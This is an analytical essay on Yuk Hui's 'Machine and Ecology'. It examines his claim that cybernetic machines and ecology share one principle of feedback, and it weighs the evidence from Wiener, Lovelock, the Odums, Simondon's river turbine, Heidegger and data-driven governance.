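# Yuk Hui's "Machine and Ecology": cybernetics, organicism and the environmental crisis

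## The essay, its basic terms and its place in Hui's work

*Machine and Ecology* (2020) is an essay by the philosopher Yuk Hui on how modern machines relate to the living environment. Hui thinks it is out of date to contrast machines, as artificial and mechanical, with ecology, as natural and organic, though people commonly do. Modern machines regulate themselves, somewhat as organisms do, and writers on the Earth's environment have come to describe nature as a self-regulating system too. Both ideas belong to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. Hui worries that this way of thinking may absorb every other, and in response he calls for many technologies, rooted in different places.

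Hui studied computer engineering at the University of Hong Kong and wrote his doctorate at Goldsmiths in London under the French philosopher of technology Bernard Stiegler. He is now a professor of philosophy in the Netherlands. His page at Erasmus University Rotterdam, *prof.dr. Y (Yuk) Hui*, lists seven monographs, the latest from 2026.

The essay first appeared in August 2020 in the journal *Angelaki*, volume 25, number 4, pages 54 to 66. The whole issue was titled *Cosmotechnics* (2020), Hui's term for the unification of a moral order and a cosmic order through technical activity. Hui wrote its introduction, and Stiegler contributed an article. The following year, Routledge published a book, also called *Cosmotechnics*, which Hui edited with the philosopher Pieter Lemmens. *Machine and ecology* (2021) is its fourth chapter. Hui then reprinted the essay on pages 43 to 66 of *Cybernetics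 for the 21st Century* (2024), an open-access anthology he edited. He describes the *Angelaki* text as "slightly different". Quotations here follow the 2024 text because it is the easiest to obtain.

### Mechanism, vitalism and organicism

Hui's argument relies on an old dispute about what explains a living thing. Mechanism is the view that things work through chains of cause and effect running one way. In a clock a spring turns the wheels, the wheels turn the hands, and nothing the hands do alters the spring. Hui takes his own examples from the eighteenth century: Jacques de Vaucanson's digesting duck and Wolfgang von Kempelen's mechanical Turk. (The Turk is an odd choice, since a human chess player sat hidden inside it.)

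The word refers mainly to a form of causation, and only secondarily to machines. Hui makes this explicit in *Cybernetics for the Twenty-First Century* (2019), an interview with the media theorist Geert Lovink, where he counts the steam engine as mechanistic along with the clock. But in the unedited version, which Lovink posted as *On Recursivity and Contingency* (2019), Hui adds that James Watt had already built certain feedback mechanisms into the steam engine. Engineers were using feedback long before anyone had a general theory of it, so the 1940s do not neatly divide mechanistic machines from later ones.

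Vitalists held that no one-way chain of causes could account for life, and that explaining living things requires a special life force. Hui rejects this force as mysterious. He prefers organicism, the view that a whole is explained by the mutual relations of its parts. For example, the heart pumps blood to the lungs, which supply the oxygen the heart needs to keep beating. An organicist takes this mutual dependence as the explanation and does not look for a further cause.

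Hui adds that organicism "finds its foundation in mathematics". This is true of Wiener but hard to reconcile with some of the other people he calls organicists, such as Friedrich Schelling, whose speculations about nature owe little to mathematics. In the interview with Lovink, Hui distinguishes two strains of organicism. One is a philosophy of nature, in which he includes Schelling, the biochemist and historian Joseph Needham, the biologist Joseph Henry Woodger and Alfred North Whitehead. He calls the other "mechano-organicism", which includes cybernetics and systems theory. The essay relies on this second strain.

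### Feedback and recursion

The word "cybernetics" comes from the Greek *kubernetes*, a steersman. The physicist André-Marie Ampère used a French form of it in 1834 for a future art of government, and Wiener made it famous with his 1948 book. In Hui's account, the two main concepts of cybernetics are information, which he defines as a measure of the degree of organization, and feedback, a process in which the result of an action is used to correct the next one.

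Hui uses letters to contrast mechanical and circular processes. A mechanical chain runs A–B–C and stops. A circular one runs A–B–C–A′, where the mark on the last letter shows that the process returns to a starting point changed by its own result. His example is an arm reaching for a bottle of water. He does not apply the letters to this example, but they fit it easily. The eyes register how far the hand is from the bottle (A), the muscles move the arm (B), the hand ends up nearer but perhaps too far to the left (C), and the eyes register the new distance (A′), which guides the next movement. The cycle repeats until the fingers close on the bottle. A clockwork arm would instead run through a fixed sequence and grasp where its builder had expected the bottle to be.

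For Hui, feedback is one kind of recursion, his wider term for any operation that keeps returning to itself in order to determine itself. He knew the word from programming, where a recursive function is one that calls itself, and he gave Lovink the example f(x) = f(x − 1) + a. To find f(3), the computer must first find f(2), which requires f(1), and so on down to a value the programmer has fixed. If f(0) is 0, then f(3) is 3a. With recursion, a few lines of code can replace a long list of instructions, and as a student Hui saw in this "the true spirit of automation".

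The formula illustrates self-reference but is a poor guide to the rest of the idea. Nothing from outside enters f(x), which gives the same answer every time, whereas the arm has to adjust to wherever the bottle is. Hui needs this openness to the outside at least as much as the loop. An unexpected event, which he calls a contingency, can wreck a mechanical system, but a recursive system in his sense absorbs the event and uses it, as an organism does and, he told Lovink, as machine learning now does too. His recursive machine is therefore closer to an adaptive machine than to what a programmer would mean by the phrase.

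Hui's definition also leaves open where the goal of a recursive process comes from. He writes that recursion moves towards an end, "be it predefined or auto-posited", meaning one fixed beforehand or set by the process itself. A thermostat's owner chooses its temperature, while nobody assigns an animal the goal of staying alive. Both count as recursive, so a reader interested in how machines differ from organisms may feel that the definition overlooks an important distinction.

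Hui has a historical reason for preferring "recursion" to the narrower term "feedback". Wiener's generation used "feedback", but the sociologist Niklas Luhmann and later "second-order" cyberneticians such as Heinz von Foerster, who applied the theory to the observers of systems as well as to the systems, used "recursion".

An organismic machine uses feedback to behave in some ways like an organism, but it is not alive. "Resemblance does not mean equivalence", Hui warns, and he thinks a misunderstanding of this point dominates the present politics of machines. He is also more careful than Wiener, who declared the quarrel between mechanism and vitalism over.

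### The argument in five steps

Hui does not number the steps of his argument, and he reaches several of them through long discussions of other authors. He begins with his target, the "dualism of critique", which is his name for the habit of basing criticism on an opposition, such as machine against nature, and never getting beyond it. In order, the steps of his argument are as follows.

1. Machines now work by feedback. Hui says this of all modern machines, and mentions smartphones, robots and spacecraft. His support comes from the history of ideas, chiefly from what Wiener and Wiener's philosophical readers thought feedback had achieved. He offers no survey of actual machines.

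2. Ecology has come to rest on the same principle. The support is again the history of ideas. Hui follows the word from nineteenth-century biology, where it meant the relations between a living being and its milieu, or surroundings, to James Lovelock's Gaia, the Earth as one self-regulating system. He exempts the strict use of the word in biology, so the claim concerns ecology as a way of thinking about the planet.

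3. Opposing the two therefore fails. This step has no evidence of its own. Hui infers it from the first two, and it is as strong as they are.

4. The logic they share totalizes, meaning that it absorbs everything different into one system. Here Hui uses a technical example, a turbine in a river, which he takes from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon. He reads it through philosophy, mainly that of Martin Heidegger, and adds an interpretation of cybernetics as Hegel's logic put into practice.

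5. The response is technodiversity grounded in locality. Technodiversity is a plurality of technologies and technical ways of thinking, which Hui conceives in parallel to biodiversity. Locality is the geography, culture and ways of thinking of a place, taken as a source of technical thought. The support is comparison between places: different regional ways of fighting insects, climate and painting in Greece and in Asia, the separate paths of technology in Europe and China.

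If the argument has a weak point, it is the move from the third step to the fourth. Someone could accept the first three steps and conclude that cybernetics is good news, since critics of modernity had long complained of the split between mind and body, or culture and nature, and cybernetics seemed to offer a way to close it. Hui recognizes this. He asks whether cybernetics might bring modernity to an end, and he cites philosophers, including Simondon, who welcomed it as the end of dualism. The charge of totalization therefore needs its own argument, because it does not follow from the failure of the old opposition. When Hui first introduces the charge, he calls it a "postulation" and qualifies it with a "maybe".

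The fifth step presupposes the fourth if it is meant as an answer to totalization, but one might want a variety of technologies for other reasons. If a pesticide does unforeseen damage in one region but not in another, that is a reason to keep local methods in use, regardless of one's view of Hegel.

### Between the books

In the essay, Hui takes for granted much that he had worked out a year earlier in *Recursivity and Contingency* (2019). That book supplies the concept of recursion and a long history of organicism, beginning with Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgment* (1790).

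Kant distinguished determinative judgment, which applies a universal rule to a particular case, from reflective judgment, which starts with the particular and has to look for the rule. In *Recursivity and Contingency* Hui treats reflective judgment as a model for any system that lets its rules emerge as it meets irregularities rather than fixing them beforehand. He gives equal weight to Kant's definition of an organic being as something "both cause and effect of itself". Kant's example is a tree, which produces another tree of the same species, builds up its own substance as it grows, and has leaves and a trunk that depend on each other. Kant was recognizably describing the circle that Hui writes as A–B–C–A′, more than 150 years before Wiener's book.

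Schelling extended the model from the single organism to nature as a whole, which he called a general organism, and Hui describes Schelling's system as a precursor of cybernetics. In *Yuk Hui's Axio-Cosmology of the Unknown*, a review of the book, Erkan (2020) instead sees Schelling as preparing the way for organicism in biology and Hegel's logic as anticipating cybernetics, especially of the second order. "Precursor" can mean either an influence or a similarity of form. Schelling and Hegel read Kant, so Kant clearly influenced them. The connection between Schelling and Wiener looks more like a similarity of form, and Wiener himself chose Leibniz as the patron saint of cybernetics.

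The later chapters turn to organology, the study of how humans relate to their tools and machines as artificial organs. Hui told Lovink that he traces it from Kant through Henri Bergson, Georges Canguilhem and Simondon to Stiegler, and that the last chapter sets out a political philosophy against the totalizing tendency of modern technology. The fourth step of the essay therefore also has a precedent in Hui's earlier work.

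Hui's introduction to the 2024 anthology shows how much the essay depends on the book. He describes the essay there as an account of how cybernetics completes the "organic condition of philosophy", by which he means that philosophers since Kant have had to take the organism as their model, whereas earlier philosophers took the clock. The essay does not list Kant among its references, and only the book explains why the story should start in 1790. For cosmotechnics, Hui relies on a still earlier book, *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016).

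*Recursivity and Contingency* was Hui's third book and became the first volume of a series only in retrospect. In the preface to *Machine and Sovereignty* (2024), Hui calls *Art and Cosmotechnics* (2021) the second volume and *Machine and Sovereignty* the third and last. In this last volume he applies his ideas to states and planet-wide machine systems. He had been working on that political project since he finished the manuscript of the first volume in the summer of 2018, but did not feel ready to pursue it straight away.

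The essay came out between the first and second volumes of the series and is part of the same argument, though it isn't one of the volumes. Hui cites it in a note to the sixth chapter of *Machine and Sovereignty*, soon after references to the biologist E. O. Wilson and to Vandana Shiva's essay on monocultures, probably for the parallel between biodiversity and technodiversity. When he repeats in *Machine and Sovereignty* that cybernetic machines no longer fit the category of mechanism, he refers readers to the 2019 book instead, and he says in the preface that he developed technodiversity in that book too. The essay's own contribution is to connect technodiversity with ecology and make it the answer to a question about machines and the environment.

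## Evidence from history: organismic machines and cybernetic ecology

Hui's historical case begins with machines. His main witness is the opening chapter of Wiener's *Cybernetics*, which is about time.

### Wiener on time and automata

Newton's laws of motion work equally well forwards and backwards in time, so the planets in a film run backwards would still obey them. Living things are different, since a chicken does not turn back into an egg. Henri Bergson built a philosophy on this difference. In his first book, from 1889, he complained that scientists treat time as a kind of space, a row of identical intervals like those between the marks on a clock face. He used the word "duration" for time as an organism lives through it. Duration never repeats, and each moment differs in quality from the one before.

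Wiener thought that physicists had already dissolved the opposition. Hui explains this with the second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy of a closed system (roughly, its disorder) tends to increase, which gives time a direction. (Hui credits the law to Sadi Carnot in 1824. Carnot laid the groundwork, but Rudolf Clausius formulated the law around 1850 and coined the word "entropy" in 1865.) Statistical mechanics then connected reversible and irreversible time. In a container of gas, each particle moves reversibly, as in Newton's mechanics, but the gas as a whole spreads out and does not gather again in one corner, because spread-out arrangements vastly outnumber the others. A machine that takes in messages from uncertain surroundings and acts on them belongs to this statistical world, so Wiener concludes that it "exists in the same sort of Bergsonian time as the living organism".

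Wiener at first infers only that Bergson gives no reason why organisms and automata should not function in essentially the same way. This removes an objection but does not establish that they do function in the same way. He then makes a much bigger claim, dismissing the whole controversy between mechanists and vitalists as a badly posed question. Irreversibility is also too common to show that a machine resembles an organism, since even a cup of coffee cools irreversibly. Bergson meant more by duration than one-way time, and a thermostat switching on for the thousandth time is not an obvious example of a qualitatively new moment. Hui says that Wiener's claim still needs historical scrutiny, but he takes it as his starting point.

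Besides his warning that resemblance is not equivalence, Hui sets another limit on the claim, which he takes from Simondon. In *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* (1958), Simondon calls a machine abstract when each part does the one job its designer gave it, and concrete when the parts do several jobs at once and depend on each other. One of his examples is the air-cooled engine. Engineers first added fins to the cylinder only to shed heat, but in later engines the same fins also stiffen the cylinder head. Machines can go on becoming more concrete in this way, but some trace of the abstract plan always remains, whereas a living being "is always already completely concrete". Nobody designed a heart and a pair of lungs separately and then fitted them together. This limit is more useful than the bare warning because it says what the difference consists in. (Organisms carry leftovers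 too, such as the useless eyes of cave fish, but these come from ancestors and not from a plan.)

Hui also quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote that cybernetics offered the first unified account of reality since Aristotelianism. Jonas goes on to criticize cybernetics in the same chapter, arguing that a self-steering torpedo serves a purpose without having one of its own, while an animal acts because it needs something. His remark is therefore good evidence of the ambitions of cybernetics, but he did not think it had achieved them.

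Hui writes that modern machines "are all cybernetic machines". Taken literally, this is false, because bicycles and three-speed electric fans have no feedback mechanism. If "modern" is meant to exclude them, the claim is true by definition. Even a smartphone is only partly cybernetic. Its charging circuit uses feedback to reduce the current as the battery fills, but the phone turns a photograph black and white by a fixed procedure, without checking the result. In his introduction to the 2024 anthology, Hui admits that cybernetics has almost vanished from university curricula, and he suggests that this might mean it is omnipresent, "like air". This is worthless as evidence, because he could equally have cited a thriving cybernetics department to support the same conclusion. Better evidence is that engineering students still learn about feedback, under the name of control engineering.

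Hui's argument does not depend on the word "all", because a few large systems with feedback are enough to refute the view that machines as such can only follow one-way chains of causes. Hui says the important change has been from single machines, like those Marx described in the factories of Manchester, to systems that connect machines and set up feedback between them, on scales up to the whole planet. An electricity grid is one such system. When demand rises, the generators slow down slightly, and their controllers respond by supplying more power.

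### From Haeckel to Gaia

The German biologist Ernst Haeckel introduced the word "ecology" in 1866 for the relations between a living being and its environment. As Hui reads him, Haeckel remained a Darwinian who held that the environment selects living beings. In the early twentieth century, Jakob von Uexküll added that animals also select from their environment. His example is the tick, which has no eyes and waits on a tree. It detects a nearby mammal by wind, warmth and the smell of butyric acid, a component of sweat, then drops, makes its way to the skin and sucks blood. Those few signals make up its *Umwelt*, the world as the tick experiences it. The rest of the forest is only part of its physical surroundings, or *Umgebung*. Hui calls fitting into an environment "adaptation" and selecting from it "adoption".

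Hui considers this biological work important but insufficient for understanding human societies, because people, unlike ticks, rebuild their environment with tools. He turns to the media theorist Marshall McLuhan for the cybernetic meaning of ecology. In 1974 McLuhan wrote that the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 had enclosed the natural world in a man-made container, and that "Nature ended and Ecology was born" at that moment. Hui takes him to mean that machines on the ground and in space now monitor and govern the Earth as a cybernetic system. The passage Hui quotes gives this reading little support, since it mentions a container and a work of art but not feedback. Sputnik is also a poor example of monitoring, because it carried no camera and did little except emit radio pulses. The passage is better evidence of how McLuhan saw the planet in 1974 than of what changed in 1957.

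James Lovelock provides stronger evidence because he used the word "cybernetic" himself. In *Gaia* (1979), he described the Earth's ecological system as "a cybernetic system with homeostatic tendencies", meaning it tends to keep its own conditions steady. His clue was the odd chemistry of the atmosphere. Oxygen and methane react with each other, for example, so for both to persist in the air, something must keep replacing them. Lovelock thought living things did this and so helped keep the planet habitable. The second claim is harder to establish, because a steady supply of a gas does not show that anything is regulating it.

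Hui concludes that, "beyond its strict use in biology", ecology is "not a concept of nature but rather a concept of cybernetics". In a note he adds that many biologists use the word for the study of relations between living and nonliving elements. A few lines after this claim, he drops the qualification and writes that "ecology is nothing natural" and that modern machines and ecology are "two discourses adhering to the same principle".

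### What ecologists counted as feedback

The exemption is also strange because biologists were among the first to make ecology cybernetic. In October 1946, two years before Wiener's book, the Yale ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson gave a paper called "Circular Causal Systems in Ecology" at the New York Academy of Sciences. He spoke straight after Wiener at the event, which Taylor (1988), in *Technocratic Optimism, H. T. Odum, and the Partial Transformation of Ecological Metaphor*, describes as in effect an open house for the Macy conferences, the interdisciplinary meetings that made cybernetics popular.

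He proposed that groups of organisms live within circular causal paths that are "self-correcting within limits". Beyond those limits, violent oscillations drive some elements of the system to extinction, and a new system takes its place. In one of his examples, which is purely physical, more carbon dioxide dissolves in the ocean when it builds up in the air. Another is the logistic equation for population growth, dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), where N is the number of animals, r is their growth rate per head when they are not crowded, and K is the number the place can support. If K is 1,000, a population of 100 grows at 90 per cent of its uncrowded rate, a population of 900 grows at 10 per cent, and a population of 1,100 shrinks. The size of the population feeds back on its growth, so it settles at K. Neither example involves sending a message, which became important later.

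Hutchinson's student Howard T. Odum took the idea further. He quoted Wiener's definition of cybernetics in his 1950 dissertation, then studied how energy passed from plants to herbivores to carnivores in Silver Springs, Florida. He drew these flows as diagrams and turned the diagrams into electrical circuits, with variable resistors he could adjust until the currents were proportional to the flows he had measured. The circuits would have given Hui a strong example of nature and machine sharing one principle, but he does not use them. Odum's brother Eugene spread the approach through his textbook, *Fundamentals of Ecology*. Bergandi (2000), in *Eco-cybernetics*, places the peak of such models between the 1950s and the 1970s.

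Cybernetic ecology therefore began inside biology, eleven years before Sputnik, and was less of a break with earlier ecology than McLuhan's slogan suggests. Earlier ecologists had compared communities of plants and animals to organisms that maintain themselves, and Taylor considers Hutchinson's self-regulating systems a small step from this idea. This supports Hui's view that cybernetics belongs to the longer history of organicism.

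In 1979 two physiologists, J. Engelberg and L. L. Boyarsky, argued in *The American Naturalist* that ecosystems are not cybernetic. According to Alcíbar (2003), in *La metáfora cibernética y los ecosistemas*, they accepted that an ecosystem has cybernetic components, such as a predator and its prey. Predators reduce the number of prey, and the shortage of prey then reduces the number of predators. But they denied that an information network joins all the parts into a whole. They also found no amplification, in which a low-energy cause produces a high-energy effect, as when the faint current in a thermostat starts a furnace. They thought that organisms in an ecosystem exchange matter and energy without any specific message, and that the stability ecologists admire merely reflects the laws of physics and chemistry.

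Several ecologists replied in 1981. Bernard Patten and Eugene Odum distinguished a primary network, through which matter and energy flow, from a secondary network of information that controls it, for instance through chemical signals. S. J. McNaughton and M. B. Coughenour described a beetle that lives on the ponderosa pine. A trace of vapour from the tree's resin helps to control the whole beetle population. It attracts females, which feed on the bark and release a scent that attracts or repels males, depending on how dense the population is. C. F. Jordan gave the example of a butterfly that lays its eggs on only one species of passionflower, as Zhao (2025) recounts in *The Holistic Features of Ecosystem Cybernetics*. Jordan thought the match too exact for coincidence and took it as a sign of feedback control.

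The beetle is a good answer to the objection about amplification, but not to the one about the whole ecosystem. A loop between one insect and one tree is the kind of component that Engelberg and Boyarsky had already granted. The same is true of the butterfly, and natural selection could produce such a close match without a network spanning the ecosystem. Alcíbar, who sides with the ecologists, argues that if some components of a food web are cybernetic, then so is the web. This does not follow, just as a thermostat in every house on a street does not amount to a thermostat for the street. The ecologists' best candidate for a link between all the parts is the decomposers, the organisms that break down dead matter and return its nutrients to the plants. But decomposers pass on matter, so they count as a cybernetic link only if a flow of matter can itself be information, which the physiologists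 denied.

The two sides were in effect using "feedback" in different senses. The physiologists meant a low-energy signal that travels through a network and controls something much larger. Any circular chain of causes that keeps some quantity within limits, as in Hutchinson's examples, was enough for the ecologists. Ecosystems are almost trivially cybernetic in this second sense, and Alcíbar himself concludes that every system is cybernetic in a very broad sense. The replies of 1981 did not settle whether ecosystems are cybernetic in the physiologists' sense.

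The ecologists' view did prevail in textbooks. Zhao describes how the fifth edition of *Fundamentals of Ecology* (2005) treats the ecosystem as a special kind of cybernetic system, with no control centre and no target state. In a grassland, for example, tiny parasitic insects keep down the insects that eat the grass, so more grass survives and there is more photosynthesis, though nothing in the grassland sets a target for the amount of grass.

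This is a problem for Hui because recursion, as he defines it, needs a goal, and on the textbook's account the grassland has none. Hui could say that a grassland sets itself the goal of persisting, but then anything that lasts would count as having a goal. He could also answer that he is comparing two discourses, not thermostats with grasslands, and his wording supports this. But a critic who opposes machines to nature is talking about real machines and real forests. To show that such a critic is wrong, the ecologists would need to be right about forests, which neither their influence nor a shared vocabulary can establish.

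Ecologists have since become more doubtful. O'Neill (2001), in *Is It Time to Bury the Ecosystem Concept?*, agrees with Hui about the origin of the concept, which he traces to a "machine analogy" in systems analysis. He regards the ecosystem as a way of looking at nature, not as something ecologists have observed, and he thinks the analogy fits badly. Ecologists draw a boundary around a lake or a small watershed and look for stabilizing feedback loops inside it, but a damaged forest recovers partly through seeds and animals that arrive from outside. Predators may also roam far beyond the boundary, so some calculations implied that an ecosystem could support half a top carnivore. Fossil pollen shows that each species moved separately over the ice ages, so no fixed community persisted for feedback to regulate.

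Bergandi reports a similar shift among landscape ecologists, who since the 1980s have emphasized variety and instability where the Odums emphasized equilibrium. Feedback remains central, and *Feedbacks* (2024), a US Geological Survey notice about a new classification of ecological feedbacks, describes them as the basic linkages of living systems. Many biologists have thus kept the idea of feedback but given up the idea of a self-balancing whole. Hui's account of ecology, which ends with Gaia, is closer to the biology of 1979 than to today's. His exemption protects him from this criticism, but it also limits his claim to how philosophers, media theorists and people like Lovelock talk about the planet.

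### General ecology

Within those limits, the media theorist Erich Hörl supports Hui's view. In the introduction to Hörl and Burton's *General Ecology* (2017), he writes that there are now "thousands of ecologies", including those of attention, media and power. He connects the word's separation from nature with "cyberneticization", the spread of cybernetic control into every area of life, and distinguishes three phases. The first began around 1900 and led to the cybernetics of Wiener's generation, with its interest in adaptation and the feedback loop. In the second, from the late 1960s, second-order cyberneticians turned to learning and to systems that produce and control themselves. In the third, since about 2000, control has, according to Hörl, moved into people's surroundings, through sensors and algorithms that steer their behaviour.

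Hui traces ecological thinking mainly through a series of authors, while Hörl proposes a cause for it. Hörl thinks that a period's dominant media and machines influence its vocabulary. He also sees promise in ecological thinking, which treats relations as prior to the things related. He hopes to use this idea to oppose a technology that reduces relations to calculable ratios.

The art historian Eric de Bruyn, in *A Proposal*, accepts that ecology owes its current prominence mostly to cybernetics. But he doubts that the biosphere has fully become a "technosphere", Hörl's term for a planet-wide technical system with a dynamic of its own, because accepting this claim would prematurely restrict the options open to artists and to politics. Such a restriction would be unwelcome, but that does not show that Hörl is wrong. De Bruyn's stronger objection is that Hörl relies on a limited history of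 cybernetics and dates the last phase "somewhat mysteriously" to around 2000. If technology drives the change in vocabulary, Hörl's account should identify which technology did so in 2000, and his references to sensors and algorithms are too broad to settle this.

A historian of concepts can explain why people in the 1950s began to draw springs as circuits, and can remind us that people once thought otherwise and could do so again. But even a perfect history of this kind would have limited use, because the origin of an idea does not make it false. Carnot was studying steam engines, and the thermodynamics that grew out of his work also applies to stars. Similarly, whatever Hutchinson learned from Wiener has no bearing on whether carbon dioxide dissolves in the ocean.

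An idea's origin does not make it harmful either. Showing harm would require a case where people who thought this way overlooked something important. Taylor describes what may be such a case, Howard Odum's study of a rain forest in Puerto Rico. The US Atomic Energy Commission committed $360,000 to the study in 1962 because it wanted to know what a nuclear war or a major reactor accident would do. The researchers exposed the forest to radiation for three months. In Odum's terms, the radiation was an input of additional energy, measured in the same way as sunlight and food.

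## A technical example and its philosophical reading: the charge of totalization

Hui thinks cybernetics puts everything into common terms, as Odum did with radiation and sunlight. Hui's main technical example is a turbine in a river.

### The turbine and the river

A generator heats up as it works, and a small one in the air may burn out. The French engineer Guimbal put a small generator into the water together with its turbine, inside a casing full of oil. As Hui retells Simondon's account, the river drives the machine and cools it, while the oil insulates the generator, keeps the water out and lubricates the moving parts. A faster current makes the generator produce more heat but also carries that heat away faster.

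A toy calculation, not taken from Hui, shows how well this can work. Suppose the machine produces 2 kW of heat per unit of flow, and the river removes 0.1 kW per unit of flow for every degree by which the machine is warmer than the water. If the flow is q and the excess temperature is T, the machine's temperature settles when 2q = 0.1q × T. The flow cancels out, so T is 20 degrees whether the river is low or in flood. With fixed cooling of 0.1 kW per degree instead, the equation becomes 2q = 0.1 × T, and the excess is 20 degrees at a flow of 1 but 60 degrees at a flow of 3. Real generators don't follow such simple proportions. If the heat rose with the square of the flow, the river-cooled machine would also reach 60 degrees at a flow of 3, but the one with fixed cooling would reach 180.

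Simondon calls the river the turbine's associated milieu, meaning the surroundings that a machine uses in its own operation and that help stabilize it. Lindberg (2022), in *Simondon écologiste?*, stresses that a technical object does not simply enter a ready-made associated milieu. The water was there before Guimbal, but it became a coolant only when he put a generator in it.

Hui describes the arrangement as feedback, and in *Machine and Sovereignty* he calls an associated milieu a negative feedback loop between a machine and its environment. This is doubtful, because the river does not run faster when the generator is hot. The flow causes both the heating and the cooling, and the two effects cancel. The only feedback in the calculation is that a hotter machine loses heat faster, which is also true of the machine with fixed cooling and of hot objects in general.

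The example better supports another of Hui's objections, that cybernetics is a formal logic that reduces the milieu to "mere functionality" so that it can become part of the machine's operation. The calculation includes only the river's flow and its capacity to carry heat, so a pipe of coolant with the same values would give the same T. Whether salmon swim up the river or people bathe in it does not affect T. Hui contrasts this reduction with Heidegger's lectures on "The Ister", Friedrich Hölderlin's hymn to the Danube, in which the river is both the place where people are at home and the journey by which they come to be at home there.

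One could reply that the calculation omits the salmon because it is only about temperature, and that leaving them out does not deny that they matter. The omission does harm only if the people who decide about the river consider nothing else. As Hui points out, Simondon also thought the technical account was not enough. In the last part of his book, he placed machines within a longer history in which an original "magic" unity splits into technics and religion, and he wanted philosophy to relate technical thought to other kinds of thought.

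### Simondon's river and Heidegger's Rhine

Simondon's reading of the turbine is hopeful. He saw a "co-naturality" between the machine and the river, and expected such machines to help end the conflict between technology and nature. His reasons are clearest in the chapter *The Process of Concretization* (1958), where he argues that a machine becomes less artificial as it develops, because it needs less and less protection from the world outside the workshop. By "artificial" he means dependent on human support rather than man-made. His example is a greenhouse double flower, bred to produce petals but no seed. Although it is a plant, it is artificial because it depends on the gardener to reproduce and on the greenhouse for its temperature and water.

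Simondon is also less of a cybernetician than Hui's account suggests. In the same chapter, he praises cybernetics as the first inductive study of technical objects, but he calls it "insufficient" because it singled out automata as a special class and assumed from the start that self-regulating machines and living beings are identical.

The turbine is a favourable example for Simondon's optimism, because a river keeps flowing after it passes through a turbine, whereas a coal-fired power station uses up its fuel. Lindberg says the turbine has no particular ecological significance in itself, and she uses a coal-fired power station as her example instead. She also finds that Simondon assumed every technological problem has a technological solution and seems to have accepted the French nuclear industry's promises about its waste.

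In *The Question Concerning Technology*, Heidegger discusses a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine. He argues that the plant turns the river into "standing reserve", a stock of power available on demand. He says the Rhine remains a river in a landscape only as a sight that the holiday industry supplies to tour groups.

Simondon and Heidegger thus take opposite attitudes to much the same kind of machine, and measuring the turbine will not decide between them. Evidence about particular rivers might help, and here Simondon's terms are more useful than Heidegger's. If a dam blocks migrating fish, so that the river has to be stocked from a hatchery, the river has become artificial in the same way as the double flower. Another plant might do no such damage. Heidegger's "standing reserve" applies equally to both plants, so it cannot help anyone choose which one to build.

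### The organic as a triumph of technology

Hui nevertheless sides with Heidegger's caution and quotes a remark from a notebook of 1939–1941. Heidegger writes that it may take a long time before people recognize the "organism" and the "organic" as the "mechanistic-technological 'triumph'" of modernity over nature, which he calls the domain of growth. The remark sounds perverse because people usually appeal to the organic against technology. One way to make sense of it is through the Greek word *organon*, which means a tool. On this reading, anyone who calls a plant an organism already thinks of it as an arrangement of parts with functions, much as an engineer thinks of a pump. If so, a machine that behaves organically is no closer to nature, because people had already redescribed nature in terms that suit machines.

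Heidegger wrote this years before Wiener's book, so he could not have been judging cybernetics, and the sentence Hui quotes contains no argument. Hui can also accept only part of it, because Heidegger calls the triumph mechanistic, while Hui's argument begins with the claim that cybernetic machines are no longer mechanistic.

When *Der Spiegel* asked Heidegger in 1966 what would take the place of philosophy, he answered "cybernetics". The German *Ende* can mean end or completion, and Hui takes Heidegger to mean that cybernetics completes a project as old as Plato. Mathieu Triclot, in another chapter of Hui's anthology, replies that Heidegger overlooked the philosophy that cyberneticians themselves were doing. Wiener and two colleagues published their founding paper on feedback in a philosophy journal in 1943.

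Hui supports the charge of totalization with the work of Gotthard Günther, a Hegelian philosopher who became a cybernetician. In 1963 Günther described cybernetics as the technical realization of Hegel's logic, in which a concept leads to its opposite and a broader concept then unites the two. Pure being, for instance, is as empty as nothing, and Hegel unites them in becoming. An autopilot does something comparable when a gust blows the aircraft off course, because it uses the deviation to correct the course. Hui concludes that cybernetic thinking uses every opposition to form a larger unity.

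The comparison is suggestive, but it fails at the point Hui needs. The autopilot makes use of the deviation, but the wind remains outside the system. A feedback system always needs something outside it to respond to, whereas Hegel's final whole has nothing outside it. Günther is also difficult to cite in support of the charge of totalization. In his introduction to the anthology, Hui reports Günther's view that cybernetics points beyond the two values of Aristotelian logic, true and false, towards a logic with three or more. This seems to lead more towards plurality than towards a single totality. The essay does not resolve the difficulty, since Hui refers readers to his 2019 book for Günther's reasoning.

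Hui could make his point better without the word "absorb". In *Machine and Sovereignty* he writes that a machine with an associated milieu can distinguish a meaningful input from noise. For the turbine, the speed of the river is a meaningful input, while everything Hölderlin wrote about the Danube is noise. On this version, whatever is different either enters the system as a function or is excluded as noise.

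### Government through data

Hui thinks that something similar has happened to people. He begins with livestock. Farmers influence the animals' behaviour by controlling their surroundings and fertility. According to Michel Foucault, governments learned to treat the population as an object of observation and knowledge, and to govern people partly by acting on their environment. Hui calls this control "molar", meaning that it deals with people in large groups, through laws that treat everyone as equal. Technology has since added a "molecular" control, which treats each person as different. It records people's relations with their environment as data and defines each individual by those relations.

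A speed limit is molar, since it is the same for every driver. An insurance company works at the molecular level if it tracks each car and adjusts each premium after every journey. Its control is also recursive, because the driver's reaction to the new premium becomes data for the next one. Hui connects such systems with Gilles Deleuze's phrase "societies of control", which Hui takes to mean more than surveillance. The systems set norms and regulate themselves, and Hui's examples range in scale from Google and London to China and the whole planet.

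He adds that this form of government became dominant during the coronavirus pandemic, but that is an exaggeration. The health codes on Chinese phones fit his description, but lockdowns and border closures applied to whole populations.

In *Machine and Sovereignty*, Hui makes a sharper criticism, arguing that a predictive model is usually closed, in that it covers a narrow domain and leaves out most of the unknown factors that could matter. By excluding the improbable, it exhausts people's possibilities while appearing to show them probabilities. An employer who hires only applicants resembling past successes, for example, will never find out how the others would have done. This danger is real, and the argument for it doesn't depend on Hegel. But Hui also gives an example of such a system failing the people who control it, when keyword censorship ends up blocking politicians' opinions.

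Unlike rivers, people can find out how a system models them and then object, cheat or go to court. Molecular control also registers more differences between people than a law does, which is odd if it is totalizing. Hui would presumably answer that this control records all these differences in one format.

### Three meanings of totalization

Hui uses "totalization" for three different things: one vocabulary describing everything, one technical system integrating everything, and the disappearance of alternatives. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

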